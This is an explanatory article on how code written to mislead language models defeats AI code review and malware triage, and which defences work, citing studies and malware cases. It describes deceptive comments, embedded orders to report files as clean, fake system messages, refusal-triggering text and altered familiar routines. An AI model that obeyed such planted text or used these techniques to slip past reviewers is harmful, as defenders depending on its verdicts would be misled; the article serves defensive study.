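# Checking what a language model says about code: ensembles, execution and human review as defences against manipulation

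## How a language model can be misled about what code does

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how text continues. Much of that text was source code, so the model can also describe in plain English what a program does. Software teams use these models to summarise code they did not write and to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Security companies use them for malware triage, a quick first sorting of suspicious files by whether they need an analyst's time. People then act on the model's answer, usually without reading the code, because they use the model to avoid having to read it.

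That arrangement gives the author of the code a reason to write for the model. Since 2025 malware authors have put text into their files that does nothing when the file runs and is there only for an AI to read. Researchers have found that ordinary-looking code can also mislead a model. A team can defend against this by cleaning the file before a model reads it, comparing several models, running a conventional program-analysis tool, executing the code and watching what it does, or asking a person. None of these catches everything, and which one helps depends a good deal on why the model was wrong.

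### Interpretation and behaviour

A model interpretation is a language model's account of what code does. It can be a summary ("this function checks a password"), a predicted output ("this prints 11") or a safety verdict ("benign"). An interpretation is correct if it matches what the code does when it runs. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) writes this as f(x) = exec(x), where f(x) is the model's interpretation of program x and exec(x) is the result of running it.

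A model's claim about code is easiest to check when it predicts an output, because anyone can run the code and compare. A summary is more open to dispute. A safety verdict is harder still to check, partly because it covers every input the program might receive, while a single run tests only one. A program's behaviour also does not always show whether it is harmful, since a remote-control tool may do the same things on a company laptop with the owner's consent and on a victim's laptop without it. A verdict is wrong if the model passes harmful code as safe (a miss), which is the error attackers mostly want, or flags harmless code (a false alarm).

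### What the machine ignores and the model reads

A source file contains statements, which are the instructions the machine carries out, as well as comments and names. Comments are notes that programmers leave for each other, and the software that prepares the code for execution discards them. The machine uses names only to tell one thing from another, so a program runs as before if a programmer consistently renames a function from "check_password" to "banana".

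A language model reads code and its comments as one stretch of text. This usually helps, because an honest comment explains a purpose that is hard to work out from the statements alone. But a comment can be false, either because a programmer changed the code and forgot to update the comment or because an attacker wrote a false one on purpose, and a false comment causes no error when the program runs.

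The analyst's request also reaches the model as text, together with the file, so the model can mistake an instruction-like sentence in the file for a real instruction. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey of malware for Cisco's security research group Talos, attributes much of the problem to this ambiguity. The security company ESET calls it an architectural weakness of today's models, which have no dependable boundary between the instructions they should follow and the material they should only examine.

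### Five kinds of manipulation

Manipulated code is code, or text inside it, written to make a model misinterpret what the code does when run. The model may report something that never happens, such as a check on user input that the program skips, or miss something that does happen, such as a back door.

The simplest kind is the deceptive comment, which makes a false claim about the code. The claim may be crude, such as saying that a security team has audited the file. It may also look like the ordinary technical comments that reviewers see all day, most of which are true. *ALIBI* (2026) studies a contributor who adds a feature with a real bug to a C or C++ project and surrounds it with comments that give invented but plausible evidence about the code. The bug is a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing and typically crashes.

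An embedded instruction is a command to the model in the file's text, for example to skip a part of the file or to report it as clean. It is a form of prompt injection, which is input that gets a model to follow somebody other than its user. In practice, embedded instructions and deceptive comments can be hard to tell apart, since an attacker can address a false claim of safety to "AI" by name. The distinction still matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands is not designed to catch a false statement about a variable.

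Familiar-pattern deception needs no English at all. Somebody takes a well-known routine and makes a small change, which the model overlooks because it recognises the routine. Bernstein and colleagues give a test for vowels as an example:

```
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

The function should return True for any vowel, but its list lacks the lower-case "u", so it returns False for that letter. The models in the study still treated it as a complete vowel test. If P is the original routine and P′ the altered one, the definition requires both that exec(P′) ≠ exec(P), so the two behave differently, and that f(P′) ≈ f(P), so the model treats them as the same. The error affects more of the program when later parts depend on the routine's result, because one wrong value can lead the model to follow the wrong branch from then on.

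Bernstein and colleagues attribute this to what they call abstraction bias. They propose that a model trained on thousands of vowel tests relies on what such tests usually do instead of analysing the one it is given. This explanation fits the results well, but the evidence for it is all behavioural because the team used commercial interfaces and could not look inside the models.

An attacker can hide harmful code without disguising it by burying it in a large amount of other code. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, a limit known as its context window, and a pipeline may cut off whatever lies beyond it. Even when the whole file fits, a few harmful lines are hard to pick out among megabytes of ordinary library code.

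The remaining kind of manipulation tries to make the model refuse to answer. AI companies train their models to decline certain requests, so an attacker can put such a request in the file in the hope that the model will stop there. If it does, it produces no interpretation of the code. The safer response is for the surrounding system to treat the refusal as a warning and pass the file to a more expensive check, a step called escalation. If the system simply records no finding, it lets the file through.

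### Honest error

Models also misread code that nobody designed to mislead them. *Beyond True or False* (2026) classifies the reasoning errors in models' vulnerability reports. Some models lose track of how data moves between variables and functions. Others collect evidence for a conclusion and ignore evidence against it, or cite variables that do not exist. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that 15.06% of the false alarms from RepoAudit, a bug-finding tool, when running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, arose because the tool overlooked branches in the code or misread the data flow, and so analysed paths that the program could never take.

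An honest error can closely resemble a planted one, as a real bug in an Android kernel driver shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes how a negative number supplied by the user could become a positive limit and lead to an overflow. A nearby check seemed to rule this out. Both an earlier filter based on a language model and a manual review missed the bug, which corresponds to a patch the vendor had already issued. As with the vowel test, the error is to rely on something that looks like the usual safeguard instead of working out what the code does.

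A model's ordinary errors occur wherever the code happens to be hard, but an attacker can choose where the error occurs, test the misleading code on a model beforehand and reuse it. A defender who knows a model's average error rate on ordinary code therefore knows little about its error rate on code from someone who wants it to fail.

Finding out why a model gave a wrong answer requires a controlled comparison, in which only the suspected cause changes. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) uses one to test the effect of the framing around a file. Models review every file five times: once with no framing, twice with a weak or a strong suggestion that it contains a vulnerability, and twice with a weak or a strong suggestion that it does not. The code stays the same, so a consistent shift in the verdicts must come from the framing. Testing changes to the code itself takes more care, because inserting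 a deceptive routine also makes the program longer and harder to analyse.

### An experiment with familiar routines

The main experiment of Bernstein and colleagues, first posted in August 2025 and presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, addresses that difficulty. The team had language models write 50 short Python functions for jobs such as data validation, text processing and security checks, and dropped those that the models under test could not reliably handle to begin with. They then inserted each of ten altered routines, none designed with the 50 functions in mind, into each function and asked the models to predict the output. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the team asked ten times for every combination, which makes 5,000 predictions per model.

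The score for a program is the share of its ten runs in which the prediction matched the real output:

(1/n) Σ 1[fᵢ(x) = exec(x)], with n = 10,

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. As a control, the team also inserted the familiar routines without the alteration, in a way that left the program's behaviour unchanged.

| Model | Original program | Familiar routine, unaltered | Familiar routine, altered |
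|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |

If the models had failed because prime-number or sorting routines were too hard for them, accuracy would also have collapsed in the middle column. It changed by only a few points there, rising for GPT-4o and falling for the other two. Nearly all of the drop comes with the alteration, which may be as small as a missing letter or a changed comparison sign.

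To test whether function names such as "sort" were misleading the models, the team replaced every name in the routines with a random string. Accuracy on the altered versions rose only from 11.7% to 18.9%. (The paper labels these two figures attack success, but they fit its other numbers only as the models' accuracy.) The models could evidently still recognise a routine from its structure. Accuracy was also low when the team carried the same alterations over by hand into other programming languages, averaging 24.6% in C, 19.3% in Rust and 21.8% in Go.

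The 8.9% figure for GPT-4o comes from ten routines chosen because they had already misled it, so it does not mean that the model overlooks nine small bugs in ten. In two searches, one for textbook algorithms and one for code of the sort found in real projects, 1,000 attempts yielded 81 and 88 routines that misled it. Attempts with some routines, such as approximations of π, often failed, for reasons the paper leaves open. But an attacker can also select the routines that work, at a cost of a few cents for each success, so the figure for selected routines is the relevant one for security. Claude and Gemini were not used in the search, yet they still fell to 17.1% and 24.1%, which weakens the case for relying on a second model to catch the error.

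Predicting the output of a short function is also a narrow task. Few people use a model for it, and a model that gets an output wrong might still notice that a program is dangerous. The study goes a little further by testing whether models could summarise the text a visitor would see on a web page. They succeeded on 65.5% of pages that contained the unaltered routines and on 12.0% of pages with the altered ones. This time the purpose was defensive, to make pages harder for AI scrapers to copy, but an intruder could use the same technique to get past a scanner.

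The makers of all three models have since replaced them, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models released in 2026. The closest evidence is the team's own later work. In the slides for their symposium talk, Bernstein and colleagues report a fall from 97.8% to 29.0% for a group of 2025 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also report success in up to 97% of attacks on coding assistants that used GPT-5. The weakness therefore persisted through at least one change of generation, and warning GPT-4o and its contemporaries about it in the prompt did not remove it. The percentages in the table don't show how large it is in the models people use now, which remains unknown.

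### Comments and bulk in malicious scripts

Cloudflare (2026) measured two of the other kinds on real malicious code. The company runs a large internet network where customers can host small programs called Workers, and it uses language models to help find abusive ones. Its researchers took 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, added varying numbers of comments falsely claiming that the code was safe, and asked seven models for a verdict, in 18,400 calls altogether. The report doesn't name the models but sorts them into "frontier" and "non-frontier", the latter being faster and cheaper.

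Without added comments, the models flagged the scripts 67.3% of the time on average. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments giving false assurances made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%, because the models treated so many assurances as grounds for suspicion. An earlier, smaller test by the same team had suggested that false assurances mostly backfire, but it showed the models only short extracts, not whole scripts with comments scattered through them.

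File size affected detection more than anything in the comments did. Detection was near 100% for scripts under 500 KB and between 12% and 18% for scripts over 3 MB, with or without comments. The large files were mostly code from legitimate libraries, with the harmful part somewhere inside.

Some of the gap between 53.3% and 99% in the figures for comments may be an effect of file size. A handful of comments makes up less than 1% of a file when the file is big, and the big files were the ones the models missed anyway. Comments most easily reach a quarter of the text in small files, which the models nearly always caught. The result for one of the cheaper models is a better sign that the comments themselves have an effect, as its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments added. But the models varied a great deal. One frontier model hardly reacted to small numbers of comments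 and went from 67% to 76% at a thousand, and another of the cheaper models reached 91%. Russian comments raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points, although the language of the comments doesn't change what a script does.

Every script in the set was malicious or abusive, so the study measures misses but not false alarms. A model that flagged every file would have scored 100%. The 99% score for heavily commented files has the same limitation, because harmless scripts with the same comments might also have been flagged.

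### Attempts in real malware

Cloudflare began its experiment after its threat researchers found a script containing thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems in several languages. They found it in March 2026 while investigating a surge of scripts that used Workers to carry VPN and proxy traffic. The script's author seems to have repeated the notices too often, since Cloudflare later found that most models are more likely to flag a script with that much repetition than one with only a few notices.

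Other attacks aim to stop the analysis. One example is macOS.Gaslight, a back door for Apple computers. SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to North Korean activity. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it contains 38 fake system messages that imitate the internal workings of an AI triage tool and report a series of faults, intended to make the tool abort or refuse. ESET found a simpler technique, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains the kind of request that models decline. The script itself downloaded and installed another piece of malware.

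Attackers have also used embedded instructions and bulk text, mostly in packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public collections. ESET cites findings by two other security firms, Socket and StepSecurity, that files in one campaign of malicious Python packages contained fake system instructions and an order to report the package as clean. It also describes a JavaScript package whose main file repeated a single phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window.

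Fetterman counts 84 samples of this kind in four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest is a short script that gives an intruder remote control of a machine. A two-line comment above it calls the script harmless and describes a function it does not contain. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is poor evidence that it works.

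None of these cases shows that any product was fooled. ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt, and the account of macOS.Gaslight gives the purpose of the fake messages but does not report that they worked. The closest figure to a success rate comes from Talos's tests, in which the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The cases don't show that such attempts fail either, because each is public only because somebody caught it. A file that got past a model and every later check would not be among them.

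Much also depends on what else examines the file. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes forbidden text as a practical trick against naive systems that put a language model first, and lists older methods that still work, such as searching the file for known patterns and applying rules about behaviour. Fetterman adds that instructions to a model have to be in plain text, so a defender can always search for them. That is fair for comments and commands, but the vowel test contains no such text.

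## Warnings, comment removal and separate readings

A team that relies on a single model can defend against manipulated code without other tools. It can warn the model, remove comments from the file, have the model read the file twice or retrain the model on manipulated examples. Apart from retraining, these measures usually need at most one extra model call, and none requires running the code. But nearly all of them act on the text in a file, so they protect better against deceptive comments and embedded instructions than against familiar-pattern deception.

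### How often a deceptive comment changes the verdict

The value of a defence against deceptive comments depends on how often such comments work. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested this with 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each written to contain one known vulnerability. Every program came in versions that differed only in their comments: one had none, one had accurate comments, and one had comments that falsely presented the code as safe. The first 30 programs also had versions with three more elaborate kinds of deceptive comment. The reviewers were five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

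In the programs without comments, the commercial models found between 89% and 96% of the vulnerabilities and the open-weight models between 53% and 72%. When deceptive comments were added, the changes in these rates ranged from a drop of four percentage points to a rise of five, and elaborate comments worked no better than simple ones.

To judge whether such shifts could be chance, Thornton used McNemar's test, which compares results for the same cases under two conditions. The test uses only the programs on which a model's result changed. Let b be the number of flaws the model found in the bare code but missed once the comments were there, and c the number it missed in the bare code but found with the comments. If the comments make no difference, each change is like a coin toss, and b and c should be about equal. For the commercial model DeepSeek Chat, b was 1 and c was 5. Six coin tosses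 split at least that unevenly in 14 of their 64 possible outcomes, so p = 14/64, or about 0.22. Researchers usually want a p below 0.05 before they rule out chance, and none of the eight models came close to that.

The test doesn't prove that the deceptive comments had no effect. Even five lost detections and no new ones would give p = 0.063, so the test could miss a real five-point effect in any one model. Across the five commercial models, deceptive comments went with 14 lost detections and 13 new ones, and across the three open-weight models with 34 lost and 40 new. Any shift in the attacker's favour was therefore small on average, although the same comments in one program did mislead three models.

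The programs were only 15 to 60 lines long, and Cloudflare's models also rarely missed anything in small files. Thornton wrote the comments once and never revised them to suit a particular model. A script counted a flaw as found if the answer contained any of a list of expected words. A model could therefore score by repeating a word from the comment, although a check of 14 answers to the elaborate comments found only one such case. Every program was vulnerable, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

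### Telling the model to distrust what it reads

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the code. The commercial models in the experiment lost the 14 detections mentioned above with an ordinary review prompt, but only 4 with this warning. Thornton also tried a prompt that made the models trace the program's data in fixed steps. They lost 10 detections with it, possibly because the procedure made them more likely to miss flaws that did not fit it. The drop from 14 to 4 is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and some of the 14 losses were probably due to chance.

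This kind of warning is meant to counter deceptive comments. It may also help against embedded instructions, though the model could still obey the file instead of the warning. The experiment does not settle this, because it excluded blatant commands on the assumption that human reviewers would notice them.

Warning the models about familiar-pattern deception had no measurable overall effect. Bernstein and colleagues gave their three models a detailed warning that explained the deception, showed an example and told them to check the logic instead of trusting its familiar look. Average accuracy on the altered routines was 16.7% both with and without the warning. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by about 3 points, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly worse. The warning may have failed because it was general and didn't point to the line that matters. This is more likely than the prompt simply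 confusing the models, since their accuracy on the unaltered routines rose slightly.

Longer reasoning seems to help more. In an exploratory test, three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were not misled by most of the patterns that had misled the earlier models. But one pattern, an altered routine for raising numbers to a power, cut their average accuracy from 100% to 13%. Claude Opus 4.1 never got it right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three, was right in 20% of attempts. The same alteration did not appear to mislead the models in other functions, so an attacker would have to search harder for patterns that fool a reasoning model.

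### Removing comments

A parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts, can delete every comment without changing what the code does. This is a stronger defence than a warning, because the model never receives any deceptive comments or any instructions embedded in comments.

Misleading text can also sit outside comments. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, put it in comments, names, sections that the compiler skips and branches that never run. For 87% of the vulnerabilities that GPT-4o had found, at least one of their edits changed the verdict. The figure for GPT-5-mini was 44%. Removing comments would clear only the first of these four places. It would also leave the text strings that a program uses as data, such as error messages, and a defender can't simply delete those because the program may need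 them.

The main objection to comment removal is that honest comments help the model. Thornton advises against it for this reason, citing a fall in DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89% when comments were removed. This is weak evidence of harm. A program stripped of its comments is the same as the bare version, on which DeepSeek Chat had already scored 89%, and the gap between the two scores is the split of 1 against 5 that was not statistically significant under McNemar's test. The removed comments were also deceptive, so the drop can hardly be due to losing accurate information, although the comments may have drawn the model's attention to the right lines.

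Accurate comments raised the same model's score from 89% to 92%. But those comments openly warned of the vulnerability, which comments in real code seldom do, so the result is weak evidence of what a team would lose by deleting ordinary, honest documentation. The loss is probably larger in big projects, where a comment may be the only visible explanation of how a function fits in with code in other files.

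Deleting comments also destroys evidence. Text addressed to an AI reviewer is reason enough to suspect a file, so before a pipeline removes comments, it should search them for such text and record what it finds.

### Flagging comments and reading the code twice

A milder measure is to leave the comments in place and flag the suspicious ones. Thornton did this with about 30 text patterns, adding a warning to the model's prompt whenever a comment matched one. The model can also read the file twice, once with comments and once without, with a flaw counted as found if the model reports it in either reading. To compare these defences, the study tested each on 57 cases in which a model had overlooked the flaw in a program with deceptive comments, and counted how many of those flaws were then found.

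| Defence | Misses recovered | Readings per file |
|---|---|---|
| Comment removal | 17 of 57 (30%) | 1 |
| Two readings | 20 of 57 (35%) | 2 |
| Comment flagging | 0 of 57 | 1 |

A fourth defence gave the model a static analyser's findings. It recovered more than any of the other three and belongs in the discussion of static analysers.

The explanation given for the zero is that deceptive comments had not caused these misses, so flagging them could not help. Some flaws were hard to find even without comments. Four of the five commercial models missed a login check whose running time leaked a secret, even in the comment-free version. The explanation is probably right for most of the misses. But the four models in the defence test had also lost ten detections when the deceptive comments were added, and flagging apparently recovered none of them. Flagging also has a more basic weakness, since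 it catches only the kinds of wording on its list of patterns.

Pooling the results of the two readings keeps every flaw that either one finds, but it also keeps the false alarms from both, which the study did not count. Comparing the readings may also be useful. If the model reports a flaw only when the comments are absent, either the comments affected its answer or the answer varied by chance, and both are reasons to escalate the file.

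The recovery rates are rough because it's unclear how the study counted 57 misses. Its own detection rates imply about 27 for the four models in the defence test.

The overall detection rates in Thornton are even harder to use, because the rates with and without a defence seem to cover different mixes of programs. The rates are 92.5% with no defence, 93.2% with comment removal, 96.1% with two readings and 95.1% with flagging. The rate with no defence covers one kind of comment on all 100 programs. The rates with a defence are consistent with 290 runs per model, which would come from two kinds of comment on all 100 programs and three elaborate kinds on the first 30. Those 30 programs were easier, partly because none was in Java, the language in which the models did worst. In the versions without comments, the models found 98.0% of the flaws in the first 30 programs and 90.5% in the other 70.

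An easier mix of programs therefore seems to raise the defences' scores. Comment removal appears to lift Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate from 94.0% to 96.9%, but the model found 95.0% of the flaws when it read all 100 programs without comments, so the like-for-like gain is about one percentage point. Flagging recovered no missed flaws, yet its score is 2.6 points higher than the score with no defence.

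### Renaming and retraining

After comments, names are the most obvious place for misleading text. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI tools for code, tested six language models and found two kinds of change that worked against all of them, renaming and fake sanitisation (code that only appears to make an input safe). A defender can also use renaming, by replacing every name with a neutral one before the model reads the code. Misleading names then have no effect, and the model has to rely on the program's structure.

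Replacing names with random ones also removes accurate names. In the experiments by Bernstein and colleagues, this raised accuracy on altered routines by about 7 points but lowered it on unaltered ones from 95.2% to 87.6%. Most code that a team reviews is not manipulated, so random names would reduce overall accuracy unless the model can learn to do without meaningful ones.

In the master's thesis *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Gonçalves (2025) tried to teach a model to do that. The model was a small version of Llama 3.2, already trained to classify C and C++ functions as vulnerable or not vulnerable, with neutral names throughout. Gonçalves then trained it further on functions altered in ways that should not affect what they do, such as changing names, rewriting loops and adding code that never runs. Further training on manipulated examples is called adversarial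 fine-tuning.

The thesis reports F1, a score that combines precision with recall. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, recall is the share of vulnerable functions that it finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Gonçalves averages the scores for the two classes. The average was 66% on unaltered functions and 59% on altered ones. Fine-tuning raised the score on altered functions to 65%. Adding a neutral-renaming step before the fine-tuned model gave a score of 63%, but it prevented attackers from influencing the verdict through names.

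All these scores are low, because guessing would get about half the answers right on a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. The set held about 1,000 functions, so the gap between 65% and 63% may be chance. The same software produced the alterations for training and testing, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who alters code in some other way. Even after fine-tuning, the heaviest alterations changed the model's verdict up to 60% of the time. A team that uses a commercial model also may not be able to retrain it.

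### Filtering out claims the code cannot support

A team can delete only the comments containing claims the model cannot check, rather than keeping or deleting them all. Zixuan Wu and Cristina Nita-Rotaru tested this defence and three others in *ALIBI*, where an adaptive attacker got deceptive comments past four vulnerability detectors in over 90% of cases. Two of the detectors, OpenVul and VulnLLM-R, are small models trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG gives GPT-4o mini descriptions of similar past vulnerabilities, and VulTrial runs a debate about the code between several copies of GPT-4o, after which one group of them produces the verdict.

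Two of the defences are instructions in the prompt. One tells the detector to distrust comments, and the other also tells it to reach a verdict from the code alone before considering them. A third defence, isolation, gets that first verdict in a separate call that shows the model the code without comments. The detector then reads the full file together with this earlier analysis and should change the verdict only if it finds a real mistake. The table gives the share of known vulnerabilities that the attacker got past each detector after revising the comments to defeat its defence.

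| Detector | No defence | Told to distrust comments | Told to judge the code first | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 93.9% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 96.2% |

Instructions made almost no difference to three of the detectors. Their output often described the comment as untrusted, but they relied on it anyway. With Vul-RAG, however, a plain instruction more than halved the attacker's success and did at least as well as isolation.

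Isolation stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R and hardly any on VulTrial. Its success depends on what happens to the first verdict afterwards, and in VulTrial the later debate could overturn it. The two-reading rule in Thornton avoids this problem because a flaw found in either reading counts, and nothing in the comments can cancel it. This also means that an accurate comment can't correct a false alarm.

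The filter worked best, though between 0.4% and 2.8% of the attacks still succeeded. Before the file reaches the detector, a separate language model deletes the comments that the visible code can't confirm. It would normally keep a comment that a loop runs ten times, for instance, but delete one about a check in another file. This test was easier than the one behind the table, because the attacker had prepared the comments against detectors without the filter and could not revise them against it. The filter is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an adaptive attacker might well find a way past it. It also deletes true comments about other files, which may be the ones a reviewer most needs.

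Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not test removing all comments, because earlier work had found that comments help detection. Removal should still work almost perfectly against this particular attack. The success rates count only flaws that a detector had found before the deceptive comment was added, and removing comments would restore the code in which it had found them.

### Why two studies of comments disagree

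Thornton found no significant effect of deceptive comments, while *ALIBI* reports a success rate above 90%. Both results can be right, mainly because the attacker in Thornton's study wrote comments once, whereas the attacker in *ALIBI* kept revising them in response to the detector's explanations. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru used a single fixed comment instead, it got past their detectors in only 2.6% to 17.3% of cases. Sun and colleagues report a similar contrast, with 13.2% success for random text in a comment and 91.5% for text refined by an automated search.

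Differences in scoring widen the gap between the two studies. *ALIBI* counts an attack as successful if any of up to 60 attempts changes the verdict, and it doesn't subtract flaws that a detector finds only when the comment is present. McNemar's test, used in Thornton's experiment, compares losses with gains. If only losses are counted, the commercial models in that experiment lost about 3% of the flaws they had found in bare code and the open-weight models about 17%, which is close to the range for the fixed comment in *ALIBI*. Some of the changed verdicts in both studies must be due to chance, and allowing 60 attempts makes a chance change more likely. But chance is unlikely to be the main cause of the 90% in *ALIBI*, because the detectors repeatedly cited the false comments as their reason for calling the code safe.

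The two studies also differ in the code and models they used. Thornton's programs were short and self-contained, so a model could see the flaw and check a comment against it. The functions in *ALIBI* came from tasks based on real C and C++ projects, where safety often depends on code in other files. A false claim about those files is hard to refute from the code the detector can see. Thornton also tested some of the strongest commercial models of early 2026, while the *ALIBI* detectors use small specialised models or the older GPT-4o family. Neither study tests a leading model against an adaptive attacker, the case that matters most to a team choosing a reviewer today.

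In the meantime, a team can make it harder for attackers to adapt by hiding its reviewer's explanations from people who submit code and by limiting how often they can resubmit. An attacker could still practise on a copy of the same model elsewhere.

### Checking every part of the file

The defences so far each deal with one kind of text. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences in a tool that cleans a file before the main model reads it. The tool first parses the code and picks out the parts most likely to contain misleading material: comments, text strings, names, and blocks of code that stand out to a model but have little connection to the rest of the program. It then examines these parts in three layers. The later layers are slower, and they skip any part that an earlier layer has flagged.

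The first layer applies fixed rules. It looks for phrases that resemble commands to a model, invisible characters and unusual punctuation. It also gives each part of the code a decoy score, salience × (1 − reachability). Salience measures how much the part stands out to a model, and reachability measures how well it connects to the program's main logic, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A prominent block that the program never uses therefore gets a high score.

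The second layer looks for statistically unusual text, which an automated search often produces. A small local model estimates the probability q of each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The token's surprise is −log q, which is large when q is small. CodeSentinel averages the highest surprise values in each part of the file, looks for short bursts of high surprise, and compares the results with normal values for parts of the same type. It scores each part separately because a few strange words would hardly affect the average for a whole file.

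Natural-looking text can pass both of these layers, so the third measures how much a suspicious part of the code influences the local model's verdict. CodeSentinel runs the model before and after replacing that part with something neutral, for example by deleting a comment or changing a name. It compares the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "vulnerable" and "safe", using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. CodeSentinel flags a comment or name if it has a large effect on the answer. This layer is the slowest, so it examines only a limited number of parts in each file.

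CodeSentinel then sends the main model a copy of the file with everything it flagged deleted or neutralised, leaving the original unchanged. Because the local model does all the scoring, the method also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

CodeSentinel reached an average F1 of 0.80 across six families of attack, compared with 0.70 for the best of three earlier tools. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged parts that an attacker had planted, with recall, the share of planted parts that the tool flagged, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that CodeSentinel stops 80% of attacks. It scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on the individual families and did worst on one designed to mislead models that audit code, which is the use that matters here.

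Cheng and colleagues also found that putting CodeSentinel in front of the main model reduced the success rate of attacks from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini and from 24.1% to 8.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But when CodeSentinel cleaned harmless code, the share of correct solutions on MBPP, a collection of small Python programming tasks, fell by about 6 percentage points.

Three attacks by somebody who knew how CodeSentinel works reduced its score from 0.82 to between 0.62 and 0.74. This score is F1 according to the paper's text but AUROC, a different measure of how well a detector separates two groups, according to its table. All three attacks exploited weaknesses in the influence layer, which is meant for natural-looking text. An attacker would also choose that kind of text to get past the other two layers.

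Familiar-pattern deception still mostly goes undetected. A changed comparison sign in a working routine is not a comment, a string or a name, and the routine is not a decoy if the program uses it. CodeSentinel might examine the incomplete list of letters in the vowel test, since that list is a string, but replacing it with a neutral string would change what the function does without revealing that a letter was missing.

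## When agreement between models is evidence

Cleaning a file does little against an altered routine, so a team may add a second model, hoping it will notice what the first missed. An ensemble combines the answers of several models, or of several runs of one model, by a fixed rule. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they tend to make different mistakes. If the same false comment would mislead three models, three "benign" verdicts from them are little better evidence than one.

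### Rules for combining answers

Under a majority vote, the ensemble adopts the verdict that more than half of its models give. The any-flag rule flags a file if at least one model flags it, and the unanimity rule flags it only if they all do. A team can also have a judge model choose between the answers, or accept an answer when all the models agree and escalate the file when they differ.

An alarm that goes off when models disagree needs a safe fallback for the cases it flags. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two systems that had one, and so didn't have to work out which program was right. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, since backup procedures allowed a safe landing. Around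 Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs gave different results.

To compare the rules, suppose that each of three models flags 5% of harmless files and misses 20% of harmful ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that when one model misjudges a file, the others are no more likely to misjudge it.

| Rule | Harmless files flagged | Harmful files missed |
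|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 20% |
| Any-flag | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Unanimity | 0.01% | 48.8% |

Suppose n models make independent errors, each with a false-alarm rate a and a miss rate m. An any-flag rule, which flags a file if at least one model does, has a false-alarm rate of 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ and a miss rate of mⁿ. A rule that requires all the models to flag the file has rates of aⁿ and 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With three models, a = 5% and m = 20%, the any-flag rule lets through 0.8% of harmful files. A disagreement alarm lets through the same share, but sends about 14% of harmless files and 48% of harmful ones to a later check for a decision.

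These rules count verdicts and ignore how confident each model is. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this hard voting and compares it with soft voting, which averages the models' probabilities. If three models give probabilities of 40%, 40% and 90% that the code is vulnerable, a hard vote passes it by two to one, while a soft vote flags it because the average is about 57%. Soft voting generally did better in the paper's tests, but it needs probabilities that commercial models often don't supply.

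### When a majority beats its members

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes two possible answers and an odd number n of voters, each of whom is right with probability p, independently of the rest. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. For three voters this comes to 3p² − 2p³, which differs from the accuracy of a single voter by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The difference is positive only if p is above one half. Three voters who are each right 90% of the time reach 97.2% together, while three who are each right 20% of the time fall to 10.4%. Adding more voters pushes the result further in the same direction, towards 100% or towards zero.

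The relevant p is accuracy on the kind of file under review. A model may be right on nine in ten ordinary files but only two in ten files from an attacker who has practised on similar models. A majority vote would then raise accuracy on ordinary files and lower it on the attacker's.

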